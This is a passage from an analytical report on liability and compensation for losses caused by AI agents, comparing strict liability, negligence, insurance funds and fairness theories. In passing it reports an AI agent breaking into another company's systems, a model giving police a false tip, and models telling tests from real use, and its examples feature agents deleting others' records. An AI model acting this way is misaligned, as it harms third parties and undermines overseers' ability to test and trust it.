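This result assumes that the court knows the figures in the table. Under strict liability a court has to measure only the harm, but under negligence it also has to work out the best level of care and find out what the developer did. Some precautions are almost impossible for a court to observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example, or, for AI, how attentively an engineer reads the test results. Strict liability encourages these precautions too, because the developer gains from anything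 that prevents a loss. Under negligence, a developer that is unsure how much care the court will require may also take too much, since spending a little more could save it from paying for the harm.

### How many firms should use the agent

Suppose again that the developer earns $20 million a year from the agent, this time after paying for the testing. Under negligence it keeps selling the agent, but under strict liability it would lose $10 million a year by doing so, and it withdraws the agent. If nobody else benefits from the agent, withdrawing it is the right decision, because the agent does more harm than good.

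Shavell uses taxis to illustrate the problem. If careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, competition keeps fares too low to cover the cost of the pedestrians' injuries. Passengers then take too many rides, and the extra rides cause extra accidents, even though every driver takes due care.

A developer can also cut back without withdrawing its product altogether. Suppose each deployer adds the same amount to the expected loss, but some are much more profitable customers than others:

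| Millions of dollars a year | Added earnings | Added expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 deployers | 9 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Next 25 | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Next 25 | 4 | 7.5 | −3.5 |
| Last 25 | 1 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| All 100 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

Under negligence the developer sells to all 100, because even the last 25 bring in some money. Under strict liability it stops at 25. In Shavell's notation, if z is the number of deployers and b(z) the benefit from serving them, the best choice maximises

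b(z) − z × (x + p(x) × h)

with care and harm now measured per deployer. A developer that is liable only for negligence leaves p(x) × h out of its calculation.

A court could in theory treat selling to too many firms as careless, but it would have to know what the agent was worth to each firm. Ramakrishnan says courts can decide that a product should never have been released, but that is easier than deciding that 25 customers was right and 100 was too many.

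Customers' own caution solves part of the problem. In the example, deployers who knew they could each expect to lose $100,000 a year would pay that much less for the agent, and the developer's earnings under negligence would fall to $10 million. The developer would still keep selling, because it does not have to pay for the outsiders' $20 million in losses. Shavell also shows that customers need to know how risky each seller is. If diners know only how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen better cannot charge more for its meals. A developer with a safer agent faces much the same problem if deployers know that AI agents sometimes fail but cannot tell which developer's agents fail least.

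This argument for strict liability applies to common activities as well as rare ones. American courts generally limit strict liability to uncommon activities, but in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell finds that no other country he examined does so.

But lawsuits are an expensive way to control activity. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, compensating the victims of the first 25 deployers' agents would cost an extra $7.5 million a year and turn the $1.5 million net gain into a $6 million loss. A levy that produced the same incentive with less legal work would be better.

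### Benefits to people who do not pay

Strict liability can also stop a worthwhile activity, such as running an agent that provides another $25 million a year in benefits to people who pay nothing for it.

The developer would make the right decision if it paid $5 million, which is the harm minus these outside benefits. It pays $30 million under strict liability and nothing under negligence. If the choice is simply whether to offer the agent, only strict liability leads to the right decision when the outside benefits are below $10 million, and only negligence does when they are above it.

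Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, apply the activity-level argument to AI. They favour strict liability for developers because developers know most about their systems' risks, can usually pay compensation, and can spread losses through their prices. They would limit this liability to risks that were predictable given the state of the art. They think firms that operate AI systems should face strict liability only for especially dangerous uses, because a heavier burden would discourage useful applications.

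That limit would exclude many of the losses this report is about. A developer can reduce the damage from unpredictable failures, as well as predictable ones, by releasing an agent to ten firms before releasing it to a hundred. This weakens the argument for the limit, which is that developers can do nothing about a danger they cannot predict. Shavell also objects that excusing unforeseeable accidents gives people less reason to find out what might go wrong.

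### When the developer has only $60 million

So far the developer has been able to pay whatever it owed. With only $60 million in assets, it is judgment-proof for the other half of a $120 million loss. Its expected payment under strict liability is therefore $15 million a year instead of $30 million. An agent that earns $20 million becomes profitable again, and the developer keeps selling it to all 100 deployers. (Its owners have even less than $60 million at stake, because the developer also has debts. The figures here ignore them.)

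The shortage of money also affects care. Suppose a new safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the chance of failure. It would prevent $15 million of expected losses, so the developer should adopt it.

| Developer's expected yearly cost, millions of dollars | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, able to pay in full | 30 | 25 |
| Strict liability, $60 million in assets | 15 | 17.5 |
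| Negligence, $60 million in assets | 15 | 10 |
| Negligence, $30 million in assets | 7.5 | 10 |

Under strict liability, the developer with $60 million rejects the safeguard because half the benefit goes to victims it could not have paid. Under negligence it adopts the safeguard, because taking due care removes its liability. Shavell shows that negligence generally preserves the incentive for care until the injurer's assets are well below the harm, and in this case the limit is $40 million. This is an advantage of negligence when developers are small, but it applies only to precautions that a court can recognise, and it does nothing to limit the amount of risky activity.

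A safeguard that makes disasters smaller may be worth nothing to the developer. If it cut the loss from $120 million to $70 million, a developer with less than $70 million would still lose everything.

Splitting strict liability between companies weakens incentives in a similar way. If a solvent developer and a solvent deployer each owed half of every loss, the $10 million safeguard would save the developer only $7.5 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, a careless developer would owe the whole loss if the deployer was careful.

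Insurance would make the full amount available, but the developer has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for $120 million of cover would be $30 million a year, twice what the developer expects to pay without insurance. A law could require the developer to buy the cover. If the insurer could check for the safeguard, it would charge $15 million less to a developer that had it, so the developer would install it. Otherwise, the developer would pay the same premium with or without the safeguard and have no reason to be careful.

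Shavell discusses two other remedies. One is to extend liability to a richer company that has some control over the risk, such as a parent company or the supplier of the base model. The other is to bar companies without enough assets from the activity, but this is a blunt method. A minimum of $120 million in assets would exclude the developer in the example even if its agent did far more good than harm.

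A rich developer can also pay too little if some victims never learn that its agent caused their losses. If only half of them found out, the developer would expect to pay $15 million a year. Doubling the damages would restore the full $30 million. This is Shavell's main justification for punitive damages, but doubling them has no effect on a company that already cannot pay the original amount.

### What victims do when somebody else pays

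Victims can often reduce their own losses. Suppose the outsiders' $80 million loss is spread over 10,000 people, who lose $8,000 each. With a one-in-four chance of failure each year, each person's expected loss is $2,000 a year. A $300 backup service would reduce the loss to $2,000 and the expected loss to $500 a year, so it is worth buying. But if the developer or a fund always pays in full, the backup costs an outsider $300 and saves them nothing.

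The usual solution is to pay less to people who were careless themselves. A fund could refuse to cover the $6,000 of losses that a sensible backup would have prevented. Most outsiders would then buy a backup if they knew they were at risk. Many wouldn't know, because they have never heard of the agent, so full compensation does little to change their behaviour. Deployers, by contrast, decide which files and accounts the agent can reach, and one that expected full compensation might give the agent access to everything.

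People also have good reason to avoid injuries that money can't fully make up for. So a promise of compensation is much less likely to make them careless around a delivery robot than careless about backing up their data.

Reducing victims' compensation when they are careless still doesn't control how much risk careful victims take on. In Shavell's example, pedestrians look both ways but walk too many miles if drivers pay for every accident. He proves that no liability rule based only on the harm and each side's care can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible under a rule that only moves money between them. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) examines dividing the loss between the two sides, but Li and colleagues note that this does not produce the ideal outcome either.

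Both sides would have the right incentives if injurers paid the state and victims bore their own losses, but the outsiders in the example would then have $80 million of losses and no compensation. For AI, it seems more important to control the activity of developers and deployers than that of outsiders, who often don't know they are taking part in anything.

### No-fault car insurance and road deaths

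Under no-fault car insurance, injured drivers claim from their own insurers, whoever caused the crash, and can sue only if the injury is serious or expensive enough. Sixteen American states had adopted it by 1975. If the prospect of a lawsuit makes people drive carefully, limiting lawsuits should have led to more deaths.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tested whether no-fault limits on lawsuits increase road deaths, using data from the 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, which could itself have affected driving, so the researchers compared them with states that had compulsory insurance and ordinary liability. They also controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to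 year. They estimated that the limits on lawsuits increased road deaths by about 6 percent, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. When they looked only at a four-year window around each change in the law, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Insurance also seemed to make some drivers less careful. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased deaths by about 2 percent. This estimate applies to people who bought insurance only because the law required it. The overall effect of compulsory insurance on deaths was unclear, possibly because people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully to avoid being caught. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, found slightly more deaths where states required drivers to buy more cover.

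Cummins, Phillips and Weiss also found that no-fault increased deaths. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, they estimated from 1982 to 1994 data that no-fault made death rates 5.5 to 9.9 percent higher, after adjusting for other differences between states. The unadjusted rate of fatal accidents was about 15 percent lower in no-fault states, but those states also had less speeding, less drinking, fewer miles driven on dangerous rural roads and better emergency services. The published version, *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2001), uses data from 1968 to 1994 and allows for the possibility that accident rates influenced which states adopted no-fault.

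Earlier studies disagreed about whether no-fault increased deaths. Cohen and Dehejia recount that Elisabeth Landes found an increase in 1982, but Zador and Lund found the opposite in 1986 after repeating her analysis with more years of data. Other researchers found no significant effect. Studies of Quebec and of Australia and New Zealand found more deaths (New Zealand's accident scheme replaced most injury lawsuits).

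The later American studies separate the effects of no-fault from those of other causes better than the early ones did, so a modest increase in deaths seems more likely than none. But the estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustments, and going from a raw rate 15 percent lower to an adjusted rate at least 5.5 percent higher is a large change.

These results are a reason not to create an AI fund that protects careless developers from lawsuits and charges every developer the same. They are not evidence about strict liability, because no-fault reduced drivers' liability for carelessness without making careful drivers liable. The size of the effect may also differ for AI. Careless drivers may die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to take care whatever the law says. A developer's managers are usually in no physical danger from their AI agent, so money may matter more to them, though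 they also have a reputation to protect.

### Workers' compensation premiums

Employers resemble AI developers more than drivers do, because both employers and developers are firms that weigh the cost of safety against the cost of claims. Many American employers pay workers' compensation premiums that rise or fall with their own claims, a practice called experience rating. Large employers' premiums follow their claims records closely. A small employer has so few claims that its insurer bases its premium mostly on its industry.

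If experience rating makes employers more careful, the effect should be strongest at large firms, whose premiums depend most on their own safety. But a fall in claims would be weak evidence of a fall in injuries, because employers can also lower their premiums by fighting claims.

An AI developer would have more opportunity to hide losses than a factory does, because an injured worker knows where the accident happened, while an outsider may need the developer's logs to find that out.

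Experience rating might also restore some of the incentives drivers lose under no-fault. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Cummins, Phillips and Weiss themselves proposed keeping no-fault car insurance and charging bad drivers much higher premiums.

### Building incentives into a fund

Suppose ten developers share the $30 million levy equally. One of them could spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that would prevent $2 million of expected losses. The levy would fall by $2 million, but the developer's share would fall by only $200,000, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard. With a risk-rated levy, which charges each developer for the losses it is likely to cause, the developer would save the full $2 million.

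A deductible, the part of each loss that the developer pays itself, gives it some incentive to take care even if the fund can't judge the risk in advance. If the developer paid the first $20 million of any failure, it would have reason to make failures rarer, but not to reduce a $120 million failure to $70 million, because it would pay $20 million either way. If it instead paid 10 percent of every loss, the smaller failure would save it $5 million, or $1.25 million a year on average. Either arrangement fails if the developer can't pay its part, so the fund should ask for a deposit or a bank guarantee.

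Recovering money from negligent developers gives them a reason to take care beyond avoiding a higher levy. A developer that skips the standard testing risks owing the whole $120 million, or as much of it as it can pay. The levy charges careful developers for the losses that occur despite their care, which influences how much they sell. A fund that combined recovery with a levy could therefore keep negligence law's main incentive, which is to take care, and add an incentive to limit risky activity, which negligence law lacks.

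Safety conditions are the most useful way to make developers with little money take care, because they apply before anything goes wrong. The fund could cover only developers that keep logs, can shut their agents down quickly, release them in stages and let outsiders test them. These conditions would be the same for a developer with $60 million as for one with $6 million. Price-Anderson relies on this approach, because reactor owners all owe the same contribution and a regulator enforces safety separately. The conditions would need regular revision, since a developer has little financial reason to exceed them.

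### Rating models that keep changing

An insurer can estimate a large factory's risk from years of claims involving much the same machines, but an AI developer may replace its model every few months. Suppose one model has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure each year, another has a 10 percent chance, and each is in use for six months. The safer model has about a 97 percent chance of finishing that period without a serious failure, and the riskier one about 95 percent. If the fund picked one of the two at random and saw no failure, the probability that it had picked the safer one would rise only from 50 to about 51 percent.

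The fund can learn much faster from small losses. If one agent makes 300 unauthorised payments a year and another makes 600, the fund can expect about 25 from the first and 50 from the second in a single month, enough to tell them apart with some confidence. The fund could base part of the levy on these losses, but an agent that rarely overspends on groceries might still be more likely than another to wipe a hundred firms' records. If the fund also charged developers for near misses, developers would have a reason not to report them.

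The fund could instead rate what it can inspect, such as whether an agent can delete files without approval, how many firms depend on it, and how quickly the developer can stop it. Some of these features depend on the company rather than the model, so they may stay the same across several releases. Test results are a weaker basis for a discount because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

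A levy can influence activity without accurate risk ratings. If the developers' agents handled 3 billion requests a year, a charge of one cent per request would raise $30 million. Each developer would pay more as its agents handled more requests, even if the fund did not know which model was safest. The charge would be too high for some developers and too low for others, and it would do little to reward care. The fund would also have to audit request counts, because developers could save money by understating them, just as a firm might understate the value of its property under general average.

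## Which innocent party should pay, as a matter of fairness

Negligence and strict liability can make a developer equally careful, but when nobody was negligent they place the loss on different people. Strict liability charges a company that did nothing wrong, while negligence leaves the loss with a stranger who had no part in causing it. Economic arguments can show which rule prevents more harm, but not whether either outcome is fair.

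### The case for leaving losses alone

Holmes gave other reasons for leaving losses with the victim besides the expense of moving them. He argued that people have to act, that the public generally gains when they do, and that private insurance could protect people more cheaply than the state could.

Holmes also argued on moral grounds that someone who could not have foreseen a harm never made a choice about it. Making that person pay, he thought, would be like making them pay for falling on a neighbour during a fit, or forcing them to insure the neighbour against lightning.

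That is a good defence for a developer whose agent fails in a way nobody could have imagined. It is weaker for the developer in the example if it knew the figures. Such a developer considered the human check and decided to save $40 million a year instead. That decision was reasonable, but unlike a fit, it was a choice about the risk.

The argument about insurance is weaker for outsiders than for deployers, because outsiders have little reason to expect the loss. A court that leaves the loss with the outsider is still choosing between the parties, because it has decided that the outsider pays.

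### One-way risks

Fletcher (1972) argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that courts should compare the risks the two sides impose on each other, without asking whether those risks were worth taking. Victims have a right to compensation if the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, any risk they imposed in return. A pilot endangers people on the ground, who do nothing to endanger the pilot, so the pilot should pay if the plane falls on someone's house. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally. If they collide and neither was careless, each bears their own loss.

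The outsiders in the example are like the people on the ground. They don't expose the developer or the deployers to any comparable danger, so under Fletcher's principle they should be able to claim from both. A user might also owe something for creating an unusual risk, for instance by telling an agent to clear space on a server that holds other people's files. The principle is less helpful for the deployers' own $40 million, because they chose to run the agent.

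The outsiders' claim could weaken as AI spreads. Fletcher thought that if we all drive, we must all accept the costs of ordinary driving. If nearly every shop and household ran an agent that could damage other people's records, the risks would be roughly mutual. Widespread use of chatbots would not make them mutual, though, because asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't endanger a stranger's files.

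Fletcher also separated the victim's right to compensation from the injurer's duty to pay. He excused people who acted under compulsion or could not have known of the danger. One of his examples is a man who sounded his horn in thick fog to warn a tug that seemed to be heading for the shore. The tug's captain was expecting a horn signal to guide him into port, and steered towards it. The man had created a serious risk, but nobody could fairly have expected him to know that the captain was waiting for a signal.

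A developer could offer the same excuse for a completely new kind of failure. The victim would then have a valid claim but nobody to pay it. Fletcher suggested that such victims might deserve priority in a social insurance scheme, which is a reason to let outsiders claim first from an AI fund.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care whether a risk runs one way. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. In the example, these support much the same answer as the one-way risk does, since the outsiders could do little except back up their files and gain little from the agent. The answers might differ for a charity that gives away a model for diagnosing rare diseases, because the charity imposes a one-way risk on patients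 but the patients get nearly all of the benefit.

### Paying in proportion to benefit

The judge in the 1880 traction engine case thought that whoever profits from a machine should pay for the fires it starts. Keating (2006) argues more generally, in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, that equals who gain equally from an activity should share its costs equally. But most risky activities benefit some people much more than others, so fairness by default requires people to bear accident costs in proportion to what they gain.

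This principle doesn't single out the developer. Suppose the agent brings the developer $20 million a year, the deployers $55 million more than they pay for it, and the general public $25 million. The $120 million loss would then divide like this:

| Millions of dollars | Yearly benefit | Fair share of the loss | Already lost | Owed to the outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
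| Deployers | 55 | 66 | 40 | 26 |
| General public | 25 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 40 | 80 |

No court could measure these benefits reliably. A solvent developer that had to pay the outsiders would charge its deployers more, which could spread part of the cost through prices. Only the public's share would have to come from taxes.

Keating also offers a reason not to charge the user. Accidents mostly come from large organised activities, which will produce some however careful everyone is, and who is involved in one is largely a matter of luck. If thousands of bank employees type the same ordinary request and the agent fails on one of them, that employee has done nothing different from the others. Keating would therefore charge accidents to the activity as a whole.

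### Responsibility without blame

Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, separates responsibility from blame with the example of tripping a stranger by accident. You are not to blame, but you should still apologise and help them up. Honoré argued that because we never know exactly how our actions will turn out, and we take the credit when they turn out well, we must also accept responsibility when they turn out badly. He called this "taking the rough with the smooth" and applied it to businesses and states as well as individuals.

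A developer that earns revenue when its agent works can't reasonably disclaim responsibility when the agent fails. Neither can a deployer that profits from the agent's work and decides which files it can access. On this view, Anthropic owed the Philadelphia police an explanation for its model's false tip even if it had tested the model with perfect care. The argument is weaker for a company that gives away a model's weights, because it no longer controls the model and may earn nothing from it.

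But responsibility in Honoré's sense need not include a legal duty to pay, and sometimes an apology is enough. He did think parents should pay when their child breaks a neighbour's window, even if the parents are not to blame. An AI agent is more like the child than like a stumble, since its developer released it knowing it might misbehave. Still, paying for a broken window rarely ruins a family, while an $80 million bill would ruin the developer in the example.

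Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, raises a further problem while discussing past emissions that contributed to climate change. People usually justify charging a blameless person by pointing to an established social practice, such as strict liability. A developer that released its agent before any such practice existed for AI could fairly object that it had no reason to expect the bill. A statute that covered only later releases would largely answer that objection.

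### The ship that stayed at the dock

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (O'Brien, 1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court made a shipowner pay for damage to a dock even though the shipowner had done nothing wrong. The steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading in Duluth in November 1905 during a storm that made it too dangerous to leave, and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing each rope as it wore through, while the waves threw the ship against the dock and caused $500 of damage.

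The court agreed that staying was prudent, but it held the shipowner liable because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. O'Brien compared the owner to a starving man, who may take the food he needs but should pay for it when he can.

The case is good authority for the idea that a person can act rightly and still owe compensation. But O'Brien limited it to deliberate use of someone else's property. If the ropes had broken without anyone's carelessness and the ship had drifted into another dock, its owner would have owed nothing. The agent failure in the example is similar because nobody chose to sacrifice the outsiders' records to save something else, so *Vincent* gives the outsiders no claim.

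Deliberate use is different because the person who gains has also chosen who will lose. If the captain's employer did not have to pay, the captain could save the ship at the dock owner's expense. Normally he would need the dock owner's permission. But in a storm, as Keating points out, the dock owner could demand almost the full value of the ship in exchange, which would be an unreasonable way to treat someone in danger. Letting the ship stay and making the employer pay for the damage avoids both problems.

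AI agents make it harder to tell deliberate use of someone's property from an accident. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, it used another company's property, but apparently no person at OpenAI had decided that it should. Hugging Face could see this as deliberate use, and OpenAI as an accident. A developer that skips an expensive precaution also makes a choice a little like the captain's, although it doesn't know whose property it is putting at risk. O'Brien's reasoning doesn't extend to that choice, because it depended on the crew's direct efforts to hold the ship against that particular dock.

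Fletcher reads *Vincent* more broadly, as a case about one-way risk. The ship endangered the dock but not the reverse, whereas two ships tied to the same buoy would endanger each other. This reading would help the outsiders. But it is hard to reconcile with what O'Brien wrote about the parted ropes, because a drifting ship also poses a one-way risk to a dock. Fletcher would have to treat the storm as an excuse for the drifting ship but not for the moored one.

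Judge Lewis, who dissented, called the damage an inevitable accident and thought changing the ropes made no difference. He added that someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships takes the risk of storms. The dock's owner could have allowed for storm damage in the fee, but an outsider harmed by an AI agent can't charge for the risk in advance.

### What contracts can settle

A deployer can bargain with the developer, and if it accepts a risk in return for a lower price, it has little reason to complain when the agent fails. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in a 2025 essay for settling more of these losses by contract and fewer in court.

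In one of Ball's proposals, AI systems would negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use. A developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover for routine tasks, but take on much less of a hospital's risk. Customers would know in advance what they would receive, instead of depending on the outcome of a lawsuit. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers that took part would get protection from tort claims. This would suit a bank better than a consumer because, as Ball acknowledged, consumers have little or no power to negotiate the terms of the software they use.

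Readers replied that outsiders have signed no contract with the developer. Even if a developer offered them one, the terms they would accept would depend on what the law would give them without it. Ball answered that people worried about AI safety focus too much on bystanders, and that contracts can protect some bystanders. He accepted that contracts would not deal with catastrophes, and perhaps not with some rarer harms to third parties.

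A developer and its deployers could agree to compensate anyone the agent harms. In the example, that promise would cost an average of $200,000 a year for each deployer, and neither side would gain much by making it while the law gives outsiders no claim. If the law made one of them liable, they would have good reason to bargain over which should bear the cost. Contract is therefore a sensible way to divide the cost of compensating outsiders, but the law must first require that compensation.

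One of the replies to Ball was that a loss should not stay with the less blameworthy party. That reply works only when somebody was careless, and in a case of residual loss neither party is to blame. The point about consent still holds, because the developer chose to release the agent and the outsider had no part in that choice.

### Is the public part of the venture?

Holmes considered and rejected the idea that the state could act as a mutual insurance company for all its citizens' accidents. The moral case for the idea is solidarity. Anyone can have a serious accident and few people can afford one, so a community should look after its unlucky members, whoever caused the harm.

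Solidarity is a strong reason to help a patient injured by a medical AI system, and an equally strong reason to help someone with the same injury from a fall, so it supports a general scheme like New Zealand's better than a special fund for AI. It also favours paying people according to need, so a family that has lost its savings has a much better claim on taxpayers than a bank that has lost $400,000. The developer would pay only its ordinary taxes.

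Another argument for charging taxpayers is that the public gains from AI. Perhaps everyone is in the venture together, like merchants with cargo on the same ship. Suppose the agent produces $25 million of public benefits a year, shared among 250 million people, or 10 cents each. The outsiders' expected loss is $20 million a year, or 8 cents each. The average person therefore gains 2 cents a year even without compensation.

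Nobody suffers the average loss, though. When the agent fails, 10,000 people lose $8,000 each. Keating objects to this kind of averaging because people lead separate lives, and a benefit to one does not make up for an injury to another. Unlike merchants, the outsiders also never decided to join the venture and cannot leave it. They seem merely exposed to the risk, even if they gain a few cents from it.

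Even if the outsiders were participants, that would not justify leaving them unpaid. General average doesn't cover accidents, but the idea of fairness behind it would then require everyone who gained to contribute to their $80 million. If the outsiders are merely exposed, the developer and the deployers should pay it. The disagreement is therefore about whether taxpayers owe a share. The best remaining reason not to compensate the outsiders is Holmes's point about the cost of moving money, which is persuasive for a $31 grocery order but much less so for a broken hip.

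### How mock jurors reassign an AI system's blame

In an American negligence trial, jurors may have to divide the fault among several parties. Some want to blame the AI system, which can't be sued and has no money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that blame goes when the law doesn't let jurors assign fault to the AI system.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans through the online research platform Prolific and gave each of them two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. The system deletes a neighbour's business records from a server they share, which costs the neighbour $100,000. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault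 again among the other three.

About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case, producing 97 such verdicts. Whether its share then went to the wrong people depends on where it should have gone. Three participants began with the same figures for one case:

| Percent of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
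| If the deployer takes the AI system's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If all three take it in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| One participant's second verdict | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Blame shifted to the victim, the user or both in 73 percent of the verdicts when compared with a rule that the deployer takes the whole share, and in 27 percent when compared with proportional sharing.

The higher figure depends on the assumption that deployers should answer for everything their systems do, as employers generally answer for their employees. Nguyen and colleagues discuss arguments for that view without endorsing it. They also wrote two of the four cases so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. About a quarter of the 97 verdicts came from those cases, where a juror had good reason not to make the deployer pay. And because every participant heard the same explanation between the two rounds,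 we can't tell from the study how many would have changed their figures without it.

In a final round, two thirds of the participants learned a legal rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the money owed. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who learned gentler rules. Some of those who crossed it gave new reasons about the facts, and none mentioned the money.

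The participants all had university degrees, and they did not hear witnesses or deliberate with others. The deployer in every case had also developed the system, so the study can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer. The cases also differ from residual loss, because participants had to allocate fault and the researchers made every victim partly to blame. The neighbour, for example, had ignored two emails recommending a backup. Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only what people think is fair, and they could be wrong.

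The results still matter in jury trials. In states such as Maryland that bar claimants who were even slightly at fault, shifting two points of blame from an AI system to the victim could eliminate the whole award. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect all the damages they are due from any one careless deployer or user. That would help when the blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim. A no-fault fund could avoid the problem.
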